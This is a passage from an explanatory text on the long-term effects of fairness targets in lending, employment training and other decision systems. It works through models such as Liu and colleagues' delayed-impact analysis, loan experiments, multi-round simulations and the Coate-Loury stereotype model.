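The outcome curve is a graph of Δμ against the share of the group that the bank approves. If the bank approves people from the highest score down, each additional 1% of the group changes the average score by 0.01 × Δ(x), where x is the score at the cutoff. As the cutoff falls, the newly approved people are less likely to repay, so each step adds less than the one before, and eventually the steps turn negative. The curve is therefore concave, and it climbs, flattens out and then falls.

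This shape depends on the expected change rising with the score, and on the bank approving people in order of score. The second condition isn't very restrictive, because Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given approval rate, approving the highest scorers first gives both the highest profit and the best average change for the group.

The earlier loan example shows where the turning points come. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. Probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.75 to 1 in group B. Now suppose that repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with repayment probability p can expect a change of

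75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive when p is above two thirds.

If the bank approves a share β of group A, its borrowers' probabilities run from 1 − β to 1 and average 1 − β/2. The average change per loan is 75 − 112.5β, and multiplying by β gives the average change across the whole group:

Δμ = 75β − 112.5β²

| Share of group A approved | Repayment probability at the cutoff | Average change in group A | Point on the curve |
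|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | +10.5 | The bank's choice with no target |
| 33% | 0.67 | +12.5 | The gain peaks |
| 47% | 0.53 | +10.5 | Relative harm begins |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0 | Active harm begins |

Relative harm also occurs to the left of the bank's own choice, at any rate below 20%.

Without a target, the bank stops well short of the peak. This follows from the paper's assumption that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. In the linear version of the model, the ratio of the bank's loss on a default to its profit on a repaid loan must be larger than the ratio of the points a borrower loses by defaulting to the points gained by repaying. Here the ratios are 4 and 2. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest.

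Under this assumption, a bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm, because everyone it approves can expect to gain. It also turns away people with repayment probabilities between 0.67 and 0.8, who would have gained on average. A fairness target can help group A by getting these people loans, but it starts to do damage when it also leads the bank to lend to people with probabilities below 0.67.

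### How far parity pushes lending

If g is group A's share of all applicants, the most profitable common rate under demographic parity is

β = 0.8 / (1 + 3g)

As before, the smaller group A is, the closer this rate comes to group B's original 80%.

| Group A's share of applicants | Approval rate | Average change in group A | Average change in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no target | 20% in A, 80% in B | +10.5 | +42.0 |
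| 50% | 32% in both | +12.5 | +21.1 |
| 18% | 52% in both | +8.6 | +31.4 |
| 5% | 70% in both | −2.3 | +38.6 |

When the groups are the same size, equal lending rates bring group A's gain almost exactly to its peak but halve group B's gain. Relative harm to group A begins when it makes up less than about 24% of applicants, and active harm begins below about 7%.

At 18%, both groups gain less on average than they would with no target, and the bank earns less too. Yet the score gap widens by only 22.8 points, compared with 31.5 without the target, so someone tracking the gap would record an improvement. This is leveling down in later scores as well as in approval rates. At 5%, the gap widens by about 41 points, more than it would without the target.

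Changes in credit scores also vary widely around the average within group A. At 18%, the bank makes 519 loans per 1,000 applicants in group A instead of 200, and defaults rise from 20 to 135. New borrowers whose probability of repaying is above two thirds gain points on average. The approved borrower least likely to repay has a probability of 0.48 and loses about 42 points on average.

Equal opportunity is less harmful in this example. It raises group A's approval rate to 31%, 42% and 51% at the three group sizes, with average score changes of +12.4, +11.6 and +8.8. It causes relative harm if group A makes up less than about 11% of applicants. It never causes active harm, because even if group A were a tiny fraction of applicants, the bank would approve only 58% of the group.

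Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If an unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of group A than of group B, and group A's rate is still on the rising side of its curve, then demographic parity leaves group A better off than it would be with no target, for some range of group sizes. If approving group A at group B's original rate would lower group A's average score, parity causes active harm whenever group A is small enough. Equal opportunity can help or harm in the same ways, but the conditions compare the groups by true positive rate instead of approval rate.

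In some settings demographic parity harms group A while equal opportunity helps it, and in others the reverse happens. The paper finds that equal opportunity is safer under certain conditions. Suppose group A's scores have the same distribution as group B's but are all lower by a fixed amount, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. If approving everyone above group A's average score would raise that average, equal opportunity leads to improvement wherever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it leads to improvement where demographic parity causes active harm. Equal opportunity can also cause relative harm by cutting group A's loans, as it did when the group had a few strong applicants and many very weak ones.

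A partial target can do better than a strict one. If the bank is penalized for the gap in approval rates instead of being required to eliminate it, a larger penalty moves group A's rate further from its original level toward the parity rate. If group A makes up 18% of applicants, a penalty weight of 0.12 brings its approval rate to 33%, where its average score peaks. Group B's rate is then 68%, which leaves a gap of 35 points. Closing the gap further lowers group A's average score.

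### The test on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The groups were Black and non-Hispanic white people, weighted at 18% and 82% to reflect the national population. The data recorded whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers used this to estimate each group's chance of repayment at each score. As in the loan example, they assumed that repaying a loan raised a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150.

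The test covered two kinds of bank. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity caused active harm to Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximization did not, and they had similar effects on Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm.

A higher ratio makes the bank stricter with both groups, so parity equalizes the rates at a lower level and has more room to help. In the loan example, a ratio of 10 would lead an unconstrained bank to approve 9% of group A and 36% of group B. The common rate under parity could not exceed 36%, which is close to group A's peak, so parity would help group A whatever the group's size.

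The scores and repayment records were real, but the lending was simulated, and the researchers chose the gains and losses instead of estimating them. The results are sensitive to that choice. In the loan example where group A is 18% of applicants, doubling the penalty for default to 300 points would change parity's effect on group A from +8.6 to −11.6. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, even approving everyone would not lower the group's average. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) point out in *The Long Arc of Fairness* that the function describing how a loan changes someone's score is hard to construct in practice. The test is good evidence that active harm can occur with realistic score distributions, but it can't show how often real lenders cause it.

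### When scores understate a group's ability to repay

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. If its scores are too low for group A, it lends that group less than it would with accurate information. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens without a fairness target and under demographic parity. They prove the same for equal opportunity if the errors lower the bank's estimate of the true positive rate.

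Underestimation strengthens the case for parity in two ways. It puts the unconstrained bank's lending rate for group A further below the peak, so the group has more to gain from additional loans. It also lowers the parity rate, making that rate less likely to overshoot the peak.

Suppose the bank in the loan example underestimates every group A applicant's repayment probability by 0.1, and group A makes up 18% of applicants. Without a parity target, the bank approves only 10% of the group, and the group's average credit score rises by 6.4 points. With the target, it approves 47%, and the average rises by 10.3 points. When the bank's estimates were accurate, parity reduced the group's gain from 10.5 points to 8.6, so an error of this size is enough to make parity the better policy for group A.

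Even if scores understated group A's chances of repaying, parity would lower the group's average score by about 0.9 points if it made up only 5% of applicants. If scores overstated those chances, the bank would unknowingly lend the group too much, leaving less room for a fairness target to help.

Whether a parity target is justified therefore depends partly on how accurate the score is. The health-care algorithm that used cost to represent illness had this kind of error, because it understated Black patients' needs. An institution that can correct the score may not need a parity target to make up for the error.

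### What refusal costs

The model assumes that being refused a loan does not change an applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may lower the score slightly, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. The assumption is still common. For example, the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also leaves refused applicants' scores unchanged.

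Even a small drop in score from being refused can change which policy is better for a group, because the policies refuse very different numbers of people. In the loan example with group A at 18% of applicants, parity is 1.9 points worse for the group than no target, but it refuses 48% of the group instead of 80%. If each refusal lowered the applicant's score by just 6 points, parity would be better for the group. With group A at 5% of applicants, each refusal would have to lower the score by about 26 points.

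Liu and colleagues show how to include any harm from refusal. The ranking of policies depends only on Δp(x) − Δn(x), where Δp(x) is the average effect of approval and Δn(x) is the average effect of refusal. An experiment that randomly approves some borderline applicants and refuses others measures this difference.

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran such an experiment with a South African lender that offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers sorted the applicants they had rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. They then received a computer instruction to approve 325 of the 787 borderline applicants, chosen at random. Officers followed the instruction only 53% of the time, so the effect of getting a loan was roughly twice the difference in outcomes between the chosen applicants and the rest.

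Six to twelve months later, people in the group selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those in the other group. Their households were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have experienced hunger in the past month. Everyone in the study had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs, perhaps by covering emergencies or the cost of getting to work. An index of all the outcomes rose by 0.07 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant improvement.

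Mental health was an exception. An index of stress and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, an effect on the edge of statistical significance. Karlan and Zinman found a significant negative effect among women but not men. However, J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, which also draws on a separate paper about mental health, reports more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men, and no significant effects among women.

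These results suggest that refusing borderline applicants can harm them, but they cover only a short stretch of the outcome curve. The study excluded the 705 applicants whom officers considered hopeless, and the officers then chose which borderline applicants to approve. The outcome curve also predicts that lending slightly past the bank's cutoff will help. Parity can require lending much further past it, as in the loan example when the last borrower approved has less than an even chance of repaying.

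Karlan and Zinman also estimate that the lender made about $32 in profit on each of these extra loans, though they warn that the estimate is imprecise. If it is roughly right, the lender had been turning away profitable customers, much as a bank does when it scores applicants too low.

A later experiment in Nigeria included applicants with lower credit scores. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues worked with a company that makes small loans through a smartphone app. The company approved a random half of the applicants in the study regardless of their score, unless it suspected fraud. About three months later, automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. The researchers ruled out large positive or negative effects on income, spending and the ability to cope with financial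 shocks.

The benefits appeared to be greatest for people with low credit scores, although this difference was not statistically significant. The outcome curve assumes that people with higher scores gain more from a loan. If the Nigerian pattern were real, lenders who approved people from the highest score down would leave those who benefit most until last, and the curve for well-being would not be concave.

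But defaulting hurt borrowers much less in Nigeria than in the model. The average first loan was about $15, and the lender charged no late fee. The 23% of borrowers who defaulted at least once lost access to its future loans. The survey also covered only 1,618 of the nearly 47,000 people in the experiment, and a three-month follow-up could miss problems that build up slowly.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes an experiment in the Philippines that offered loans to borderline applicants at about 60% annual interest. After 11 to 22 months, those offered loans had fewer businesses and employees and slightly lower subjective well-being than the comparison group, but were better able to cope with risk. Björkegren and colleagues note that research on payday loans in wealthy countries has found both benefits and harms.

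The experiments make it hard to defend the general assumption that refusing a loan doesn't harm the applicant, because getting a loan was sometimes clearly better for applicants than being refused. But none of the experiments tested a parity target or a large expansion of lending to one group.

The assumption that a profit-maximizing lender causes no active harm can fail when interest is high, because the lender has less reason to be cautious. A borrower who took 1,000 rand from the South African lender owed 1,470 over four months. Ignoring costs, the lender lost 1,000 if the borrower paid nothing and gained 470 if they paid in full. That loss-to-gain ratio of about 2.1 is barely above the borrower's ratio of 2 in the loan example. If defaulters made just one of the four payments, the ratio would drop to about 1.3, below the borrower's, and the lender could profit from loans that lower the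 average borrower's score.

### Whether credit scores track welfare

In the credit-score test, active harm means that a group's average score falls. As Schwöbel and Remmers observe, the model uses the score as its measure of a person's well-being. Many of the theoretical results also hold if Δ stands for any change in well-being, rather than a change in credit score. But the numbers, and the conclusion that demographic parity harmed Black borrowers in the simulation, depend on equating the score with well-being.

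The South African experiment measured credit scores as well as living conditions. People in the group selected for approval were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score a year after applying, and 6.7 points more likely after two years. Among those with a score, the scores were no different. The loans improved people's economic circumstances without raising their scores, so a model that tracked only the score would have missed most of the benefit.

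Finding no effect on scores is consistent with the values that Liu and colleagues assumed. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the extra loans. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, scores would rise by an average of about 11 points per loan, or about 5 points per person in a group where half the people got one. An effect that small would have been hard to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

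People with higher scores did slightly worse on the index of outcomes (a correlation of −0.10), which is more worrying for the use of the score as a measure of welfare. The correlation comes only from borderline applicants, who may be too similar to one another to show a relationship that exists in the wider population. Having a score at all had a weak positive correlation with the index (0.12).

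Repaying a loan may not raise a score much either. Zinman, Karlan and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied an American loan designed to improve borrowers' credit. On average, encouraging people to take the loan did not change their chance of having a score or the score itself, though the effects differed between people with and without existing loans.

A lower score can hurt people by making future loans harder to get. But a fall in a group's average score is weaker evidence of harm than the term "active harm" suggests, and a target that leaves scores unchanged may still make people's lives better or worse.

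### When the bank gains too

Lending more to group A costs the bank money at first, but borrowers who repay may return as better customers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change the people they describe, shows that the one-step model fits within this field. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use similar lending dynamics to ask when a fairer policy is also better for the bank, once that policy is applied to the population it has changed.

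A bank expects no profit from lending to an applicant exactly at its break-even point. If the bank refuses her, her score stays the same, and it still expects no profit from lending to her next time. If it approves her and she repays, her score rises and the next loan is profitable. If she defaults, her score falls below the cutoff and the bank can refuse her next time. So the bank can gain from approving her the first time, even though it expects no profit from that loan.

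Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this can make a bank regret giving fairness too little weight. They first consider a fairness measure that counts only the worse-off group's burden and never leads the bank to lower any group's approval rate. Suppose that approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than refusing them would. Then every fairness weight below some level is dominated after deployment, meaning that a higher weight would have been at least as good for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them.

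A parity gap can also lower the better-off group's approval rate, so it must meet a further condition, that the bank's later gain from group A outweighs its loss from group B. On the American credit-score data, small fairness weights were again dominated when the bank counted only the profits and losses on loans it made.

The bank's gain does not prove that borrowers gained. The study's fairness measure depends on whom the bank refuses, so a group can do better on it while its credit scores fall. The bank can also profit from the borrowers whose scores rose and stop lending to those whose scores fell, even if the average borrower ended up worse off.

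The problem is worse if the bank judges its policy by prediction errors, including the error of refusing someone who would have repaid. An applicant with an even chance of repaying is hard to classify. If a default cuts that chance to 10%, refusing her next time has a 90% chance of being correct. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender's measured performance can improve because applicants have become less able to repay.

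## What happens when decisions repeat for many rounds

The one-step lending model stops after one set of loans. A real bank goes on to decide the next set, under conditions its earlier decisions have changed. Some borrowers have become better able to repay and others less able. Some applicants have given up on the bank. The bank also has new repayment records to learn from, though only for the people it approved. Research on long-term fairness studies where such a sequence of decisions leads. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) defines long-term fairness as achieving and maintaining fairness over time rather than in isolated decisions. In the models below, people improve, decline or leave according to fixed rules and don't plan ahead.

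### How a group's qualification rate settles

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, divide each group into qualified people, who would repay a loan, and unqualified people, who would not. A person may switch categories after each decision. Their chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and whether the bank approved them, so each group has four transition probabilities.

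Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, k the average chance that a qualified member stays qualified, and m the average chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified. Then

q in the next round = q × k + (1 − q) × m

The bank's decisions affect k and m. If it approves more unqualified people, for example, m moves toward the transition probability for unqualified people with loans. The group is in equilibrium when as many people become qualified as stop being qualified:

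(1 − q) × m = q × (1 − k), which gives q = m / (m + 1 − k)

The researchers prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the bank's cutoffs change smoothly with the groups' qualification rates and no transition is certain or impossible. In their model, the bank sees only a score that imperfectly indicates who is qualified. The simpler example here uses invented numbers and assumes the bank knows exactly who would repay.

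| Situation this round | Chance of being qualified next round, group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 80% | 90% |
| Qualified, refused | not needed | 70% |
| Unqualified, approved | 40% or 10% | not needed |
| Unqualified, refused | 20% | 30% |

Without a fairness target, the bank approves only qualified people. Group A settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 50% qualified and group B at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and this 25-point gap lasts indefinitely.

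### The same target over several rounds

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) show in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* that a bank with perfect information will choose one of two methods once it has to satisfy demographic parity. With over-acceptance, it approves all qualified applicants and adds unqualified ones from group A until the approval rates match. With under-acceptance, it turns away qualified applicants from group B instead.

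The bank's choice depends on loan profits and group sizes. For each extra 1% of group B it approves, the bank must also approve an extra 1% of group A, who will default. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, as before, this is profitable only if group B is more than four times as large as group A. So the bank over-accepts if group A makes up less than 20% of applicants and under-accepts if it makes up more.

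The table tracks both methods from the old equilibrium. It shows over-acceptance twice because the result depends on how a loan affects an unqualified borrower in group A. In one version, the loan raises the borrower's chance of qualifying next time from 20% to 40%. In the other, it lowers that chance to 10%, perhaps because defaulting damages the borrower's finances.

| Round | Over-acceptance, loans help | Under-acceptance | Over-acceptance, loans hurt |
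|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 50%, B 75% | A 50%, B 75% | A 50%, B 75% |
| 1 | A 55%, B 75% | A 50%, B 70% | A 47.5%, B 75% |
| 2 | A 57%, B 75% | A 50%, B 68% | A 45.8%, B 75% |
| 3 | A 57.8%, B 75% | A 50%, B 67.2% | A 44.5%, B 75% |
| 4 | A 58.1%, B 75% | A 50%, B 66.9% | A 43.7%, B 75% |
| Eventually | A 58.3%, B 75% | A 50%, B 66.7% | A 41.7%, B 75% |
| Final gap | 16.7 points | 16.7 points | 33.3 points |

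In all three columns, the bank's approval rates are equal in every round. In the first two, the qualification gap also shrinks by the same amount each round. But over-acceptance shrinks it by making group A more qualified, while under-acceptance makes group B less qualified and leaves group A at 50%. An auditor who tracked the long-run qualification gap, which seems a much better measure than the approval gap, still couldn't tell leveling down from improvement.

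The last column has the same bank and target as the first, and only one probability differs. Here the gap grows by a third, and by the end, 44% of the bank's loans to group A go to people who can't repay them.

### When parity narrows the gap

Zhang, Tu and colleagues describe how approval may give people a "leg-up", through better resources or encouragement, or reduce their motivation to become or stay qualified. Suppose scores are equally informative about both groups, which differ only in their transition probabilities. If the leg-up is stronger for qualified and unqualified people alike, demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the eventual gap in qualification and can narrow it. If the loss of motivation is stronger for everyone, neither target can narrow the gap, and both can widen it. Group A remains less qualified in both cases.

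The gap can also come from the scores. Suppose both groups have the same transition probabilities and their qualified members score alike, but unqualified people score lower in group A than in group B. The bank then mistakes fewer of group A's unqualified members for good borrowers, so fewer of them benefit from a loan. If repaid loans are profitable enough relative to defaults, equal opportunity always narrows this gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it, leaving group B less qualified.

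If the groups would have reached the same qualification rate without a target, but their scores follow different distributions, imposing either target creates a gap between their rates. All these results assume a single equilibrium, which is guaranteed if the bank's decisions have little enough influence on people's later qualifications.

Ordinary lending may fit neither clear case, because approval can help qualified people and hurt unqualified ones, as in the one-step model and the last column of the worked example. Zhang, Tu and colleagues have no general result for this pattern and warn that slight changes in the scores or probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

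This helps explain an apparent conflict between results from the American credit-score data. In the one-step test, demographic parity could lower Black borrowers' average score. When Zhang, Tu and colleagues simulated many rounds with the same kind of data, demographic parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. But they assumed that approval helps everyone, including people who can't repay. They base this assumption on research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment, but a parity target doesn't require lenders to provide that kind of support.

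Some systems never reach a steady state. The researchers also used records from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, to simulate jailing people based on their predicted risk of reoffending, with no fairness target. They tried 125 sets of probabilities in which jail made reoffending less likely. In 29% of them, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling. A plausible reason is that a high rate leads to more jailing, which lowers the rate, which leads to less jailing, so the rate rises again. Evaluations of such a system could reach opposite conclusions in different years.

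### Equality at a lower level

In the worked example, the gap under parity never closes because the groups have different transition probabilities. Mouzannar and colleagues instead assume that both groups respond to the bank in the same way. Even then, without a target, the groups can remain at different levels of qualification, because several levels may be stable. A group with few qualified people receives few loans, which may keep its level low, while a group that starts at a higher level settles at a higher one.

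Under-acceptance is then almost certain to produce equality. In this model, k and m depend only on a group's selection rates: the share of the group that is qualified and approved, and the share that is unqualified and approved. Under-acceptance makes both of these the same in the two groups, so k and m are the same too, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

next gap = (k − m) × current gap

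Mouzannar and colleagues assume that qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified, so k − m lies between 0 and 1, and the gap shrinks toward zero. But the bank still approves all of group A's qualified members, as it would without a target, so group A's qualification rate is the same as it would have been. The gap closes because group B's rate falls to group A's level. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the population ends up no more qualified than it would have been without a target, and possibly less.

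Over-acceptance, by contrast, may not bring the groups together, since group A could settle at a new level still below group B's. If the groups do converge, the population is at least as qualified as it would have been without the target. Mouzannar and colleagues relate this to the dispute over the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that admitting underqualified students to selective colleges leaves fewer of them qualified. In their model, either side can be right, depending on whether the groups converge.

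Over-acceptance can be profitable in the long run. Suppose the groups would have become equal anyway, but slowly. If the extra approvals speed this up enough, the institution gains more from having qualified applicants sooner than it loses on the unqualified people it approves. An institution that looks only one round ahead would see only the loss.

### When badly served groups leave

The models so far keep each group the same size. In practice, people stop using a service that works badly for them. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe this with one equation for each group:

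users next round = users now × retention rate + new arrivals

If the retention rate is constant, a group's size settles at arrivals per round / (1 − retention rate). Suppose 100 people from each group join every month. If the service keeps 90% of group B's users each month and 80% of group A's, group B levels off at 1,000 users and group A at 500.

However, the retention rates may not stay constant. An institution that minimizes its total number of errors gives more weight to the larger group. Suppose a fairness rule prevents the institution from moving one group's cutoff without moving the other's. As group A shrinks, the institution moves both cutoffs toward the ones that suit group B. Its decisions about group A get worse, more of group A leaves, and the cycle repeats.

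Zhang, Tekin and colleagues prove that this can happen under demographic parity, under equal false positive rates (which they call equal opportunity), and under a single cutoff for everyone. The parity rule helps cause it, because with no rule linking the groups, the institution would give each group its own most accurate cutoff, and the groups' sizes wouldn't matter as long as their characteristics stayed the same. But an institution that already uses a single cutoff has the same problem without any parity target.

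The decline can speed up if the people who remain differ from those who left. For instance, creditworthy members of group A may leave faster because the bank keeps refusing them, which changes the mix of applicants. The paper proves that the decline accelerates if this mix changes slowly compared with group size. The acceleration comes from the changing mix, not directly from the parity rule.

If people leave because of errors, equal error rates would keep each group's share of users in line with its share of arrivals, and the researchers recommend this target for that case. But a system can again equalize errors by making more of them in group B. In the example, group B's retention would then fall to 80%, and both groups would level off at 500 users, with equal shares but no gain for group A.

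Departures can also make a system look fairer than it is. In the workshop paper *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated five rounds of lending to invented applicants. Creditworthy applicants left after two refusals in a row. Any refused applicant left if, among the ten people they knew, the bank refused members of their own group more often than others. Anyone the bank correctly identified as unable to repay also left. The researchers scored unfairness by how far the groups' outcomes had diverged over time, with zero meaning perfectly fair.

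| Lender's target | Difference in retention between groups, round 2 | Applicants remaining, round 5 | Unfairness score, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 points | 15.0% | 0.24 |
| Equal opportunity | 4.2 points | 22.4% | 0.33 |
| Demographic parity | 9.4 points | 18.0% | 0.61 |

Both targets kept more applicants than using no target and reduced the difference between groups in who left, although under demographic parity the advantaged group now left faster. Both also had worse unfairness scores than no target, partly because, without a target, so many disadvantaged applicants had left that the remaining population looked more equal. When the researchers kept everyone in the simulation, the score without a target got worse.

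This simulation is not realistic enough to support conclusions about actual lenders. The simulated bank lost 85% of its applicants in five rounds, which few real banks do. The simulation also gave the advantaged group a larger improvement in every round, whatever the bank did, so its design produced some of the divergence.

### What the system learns from its own decisions

A shrinking group also supplies less training data. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which is less accurate for non-native speakers. If these speakers stop using it, the developer collects fewer recordings of non-native speech, and the next version may be even less accurate for them.

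A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its scores are too low for group A, it refuses many good borrowers, and its records won't show the mistake. A parity target could help, because the bank would lend to more people in group A and see whether they repay. If the scores were accurate, the extra loans would mostly confirm that, and more borrowers would default.

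A successful decision can also make a fair model unfair. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model with equal error rates in its training data will no longer have them after deployment. Suppose an employment office predicts who will stay unemployed and gives those people training. If the training works, some of them find jobs, and the predictions about them now count as errors. The number of these errors in each group depends on how the office allocated the training and how well the training worked, so error rates that started out equal need not stay equal.

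### The lending model over many rounds

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google that extend the one-step lending model to many rounds. In each round, the bank receives applicants, applies its cutoffs, observes who repays, and updates the cutoffs. The researchers compared a bank that maximized profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity.

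In the one-step test on American credit scores, these two policies had similar effects on Black borrowers' average score, but over many rounds their effects diverged. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, which led to more defaults, and the gap in average credit became wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on how much the loans were worth to the borrowers, which neither the credit gap nor the number of loans measures. Srinivasan presents these results as charts, without giving the size of the differences.

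The simulations also showed that equal true positive rates in every round can still produce unequal rates overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of would-be repayers in both groups one year and 80% the next. Each group has 300 would-be repayers in the first year. In the second, group B still has 300, but defaults have reduced group A's number to 100. An annual audit would find no gap in either year, but over the two years the bank approves 230 of 400 would-be repayers in group A, or 57.5%, and 390 of 600 in group B, or 65%. Group A's overall rate is lower because it had fewer would-be repayers in the year with the higher approval rate.

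### Training for the unemployed in Switzerland

Several countries use algorithms to predict which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time, so that employment offices can decide whom to help. Zezulka and Genin tested fairness targets in this setting, using Swiss records of about 100,000 people who registered as unemployed in 2003. Among them, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed.

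The study used 64,296 of these records, half to fit the models and half to simulate policies. The researchers first estimated how much each of six kinds of program would change each person's risk. Vocational and computer courses reduced it by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search programs, by far the most common kind, slightly increased it. They then ranked people by predicted risk and assigned them to programs in that order until the places ran out. They repeated this with risk scores adjusted toward demographic parity or equal opportunity.

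The table shows results for one version of the policy, which prioritizes the people at highest risk and puts each of them in the best program for them that still has places.

| Program places | Target for the risk scores | Long-term unemployment, women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Same number as in 2003 | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
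| Same number as in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Both targets produced a larger gender gap than unadjusted scores in every version of the policy. Women's actual risk was higher than men's, so the unadjusted scores sent more women to effective programs. The model also had a true positive rate 17 points higher for women, which made them the better-served group by the standard of equal opportunity. Adjusting the scores brought women's predicted risk closer to men's, and the two groups ended up with roughly equal numbers of places in the effective programs. The pattern was similar for Swiss citizens and non-citizens, whose long-term unemployment rates differed by almost 16 points.

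This is mostly redistribution in the wrong direction rather than leveling down. With five times as many places, the equal opportunity target left women's unemployment 1.1 points higher and men's 1.0 points lower. Zezulka and Genin also conclude that the targets hinder efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but in the table's comparisons, the overall rate is almost the same with or without the target.

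The study is stronger than the lending simulations because its estimates of the programs' effects are based on the later employment of real people. Those estimates could still be wrong if caseworkers in 2003 chose programs for reasons that are missing from the records. The results for larger programs also assume that a course works equally well when five times as many people take it, although more graduates might compete for the same jobs. The simulation covers only one round and assumes that the policy doesn't change who becomes unemployed later, so it shows how a target affects people's lives after a decision but not what happens when decisions repeat.

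### How much of the evidence is simulation

The lending and group-departure studies used real data at most as a starting point. The credit scores, criminal records and census data came from actual people, but the researchers chose the equations that produced every change from one round to the next. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier work, including the Google simulations, for assuming that the link between a decision and its later effects is known. More recent work also relies on simulation. *MAFE* (2025), for example, provides simulated environments for lending, health care and education in which several decision-makers interact.

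There is observed evidence for parts of the process. The South African and Nigerian experiments measured how loans affected applicants whom a lender would normally refuse, which is the kind of information needed to estimate the transition probabilities. In Amsterdam's pilot, a model's bias reversed once the city used it on new applicants. Neither loan experiment imposed a parity target, and none of the three studies followed people through repeated decisions under one.

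A lender could gather much of the missing evidence by running an experiment like the South African one with group A applicants it would otherwise refuse, and tracking their ability to repay over several rounds.

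## How parity rules change the incentive to qualify

In the models of repeated lending, people become more or less qualified at fixed rates after each decision. But people often choose whether to qualify by studying or training for a job, and their choice depends on how they expect colleges or employers to select them. A parity rule can strengthen or weaken a group's reason to acquire skills, depending on how the institution complies with it.

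### How a stereotype confirms itself

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study employers who fill a better-paid job from two groups of workers. Each worker first decides whether to pay for the training the job requires. The cost varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups, so neither group is inherently less able. Employers then see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker trained.

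Let π be the share of a group that the employer expects to be qualified. If a test result has probability f_q among qualified workers and f_u among unqualified ones, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a worker with that result is qualified:

π × f_q / [π × f_q + (1 − π) × f_u]

The employer promotes the worker if this chance is high enough to make the promotion profitable on average. The less it expects of a group, the better the test result it demands from that group's members.

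For the worker, training is worthwhile if

value of the better job × (chance of promotion if trained − chance if untrained) > cost of training

The difference in brackets is small when the employer's standard is very high, because hardly anyone gets promoted, or very low, because nearly everyone does. The incentive to train is strongest somewhere in between.

The system is in equilibrium when the share of each group that trains matches what employers expected, and more than one share can meet this condition. If employers expect few people in group A to be qualified, they hold group A to a high standard, fewer of its members find training worthwhile, and the expectation proves correct. Coate and Loury call this belief a negative stereotype. It is accurate, but the employers' own standard causes the difference between the groups. A single employer can't raise the share that trains by lowering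 its standard, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Group A and employers would both be better off if employers expected more of the group to be qualified, since more of its members would get the better job and employers would have more qualified candidates.

### How a quota can weaken the incentive

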